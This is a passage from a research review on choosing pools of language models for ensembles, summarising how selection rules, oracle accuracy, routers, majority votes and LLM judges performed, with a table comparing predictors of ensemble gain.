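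Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, tested eight simple selection rules against a stricter baseline. They had 23 models, from 2 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, answer three sets of hard science questions five times each. Six of the rules ranked models by size, accuracy, how unusual their correct answers were, how unusual their errors were, or one of two mixtures of accuracy and diversity. The seventh grouped models by family, and in the eighth, GPT-5 chose models from descriptions of them and the test.

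For each pool, the researchers calculated the oracle's accuracy and then ran three real systems: a router that sends each question to one model, a majority vote, and a language model that judges the answers. They measured each system's gain over the pool's best member. For the vote, the baseline was a majority vote over five answers from the best member. For the judge, it was the answer the judge picked from those five.

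The oracle's accuracy was a poor forecast of the gain. It always rises as a pool grows, and it was highest for pools of the most accurate models. The real systems nearly always got worse as pools grew, and most ended below the best member. Pools chosen for unusual correct answers had low oracle accuracy but worked best with the router, although they rarely beat the best model. Under majority vote, the pools chosen for diversity lost the most on two of the three benchmarks. Less accurate models tend to have more unusual sets of correct answers, so selecting for such sets favours weak models.

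Single-family pools did best relative to their strongest member, mainly because they lost least. Pools of Google's Gemma models usually beat their strongest member, while results for other families varied. This seems to contradict Turkmen and colleagues, whose method gained by mixing families, but they started from the strongest model and learned how to weigh each answer, whereas Marjanović and colleagues gave every vote equal weight. Single-family pools were also small, since each family had few models, and small pools lost less under every rule.

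Repeated answers from one model were a strong baseline. On Humanity's Last Exam, the largest of the three sets, the best accuracy from a single model was 29.4% with one answer, 32.2% with a vote over five answers, and 36.5% when a judge chose among the five.

Model cards were little help. Two models specialised in physics or chemistry scored lower in those subjects than the general Llama model built on the same base. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict how a combined system will perform without first testing the candidate models.

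### What each predictor needs

| Predictor | Data it needs | Baseline | Test on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap law (Ali) | Graded answers on the target task | Best member of the pair | Two new tasks, same ten models |
| Mutual information (Turkmen and colleagues) | Thousands of graded answers on the target task | Most accurate models, same number | New questions from the same benchmarks |
| Accuracy plus diversity (Teng and colleagues) | Graded answers and option probabilities | Most accurate models, same number | Six further benchmarks, same eleven models |
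| Generative-process diversity (Tieman and Markou) | Ungraded chat answers | Random groups of equal accuracy | Ten benchmarks unrelated to the prompts, same 38 models |
| Model family (Marjanović and colleagues) | Neither grades nor sample answers | Best member of the pool | Three science benchmarks, results vary by family |

The gains are hard to compare because the baselines differ. Teng and colleagues found a gain of 0.8 points over a team of accurate models, and Tieman and Markou found a similar gain in correct answers over groups of equal accuracy, but neither figure measures an ensemble's gain over its best member. The swap law forecasts that gain, but its combined vote uses 48 answers per question, while the primary alone uses 24. Only Teng and colleagues also tested a single model that answers as often as the whole team. Their team beat it by 3.6 points, with the help of a learned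 combination rule.

The chat score is computed on open-ended writing and applied without adjustment to graded questions, the largest change of task in the table. The swap law keeps its two conversion rates but needs new accuracies for each test. Every predictor was built with data from the same models it was then tested on. A developer adding a newly released model to a pool would have to collect its answers first, and no experiment here measured how well a predictor calibrated on older models ranks a new one.
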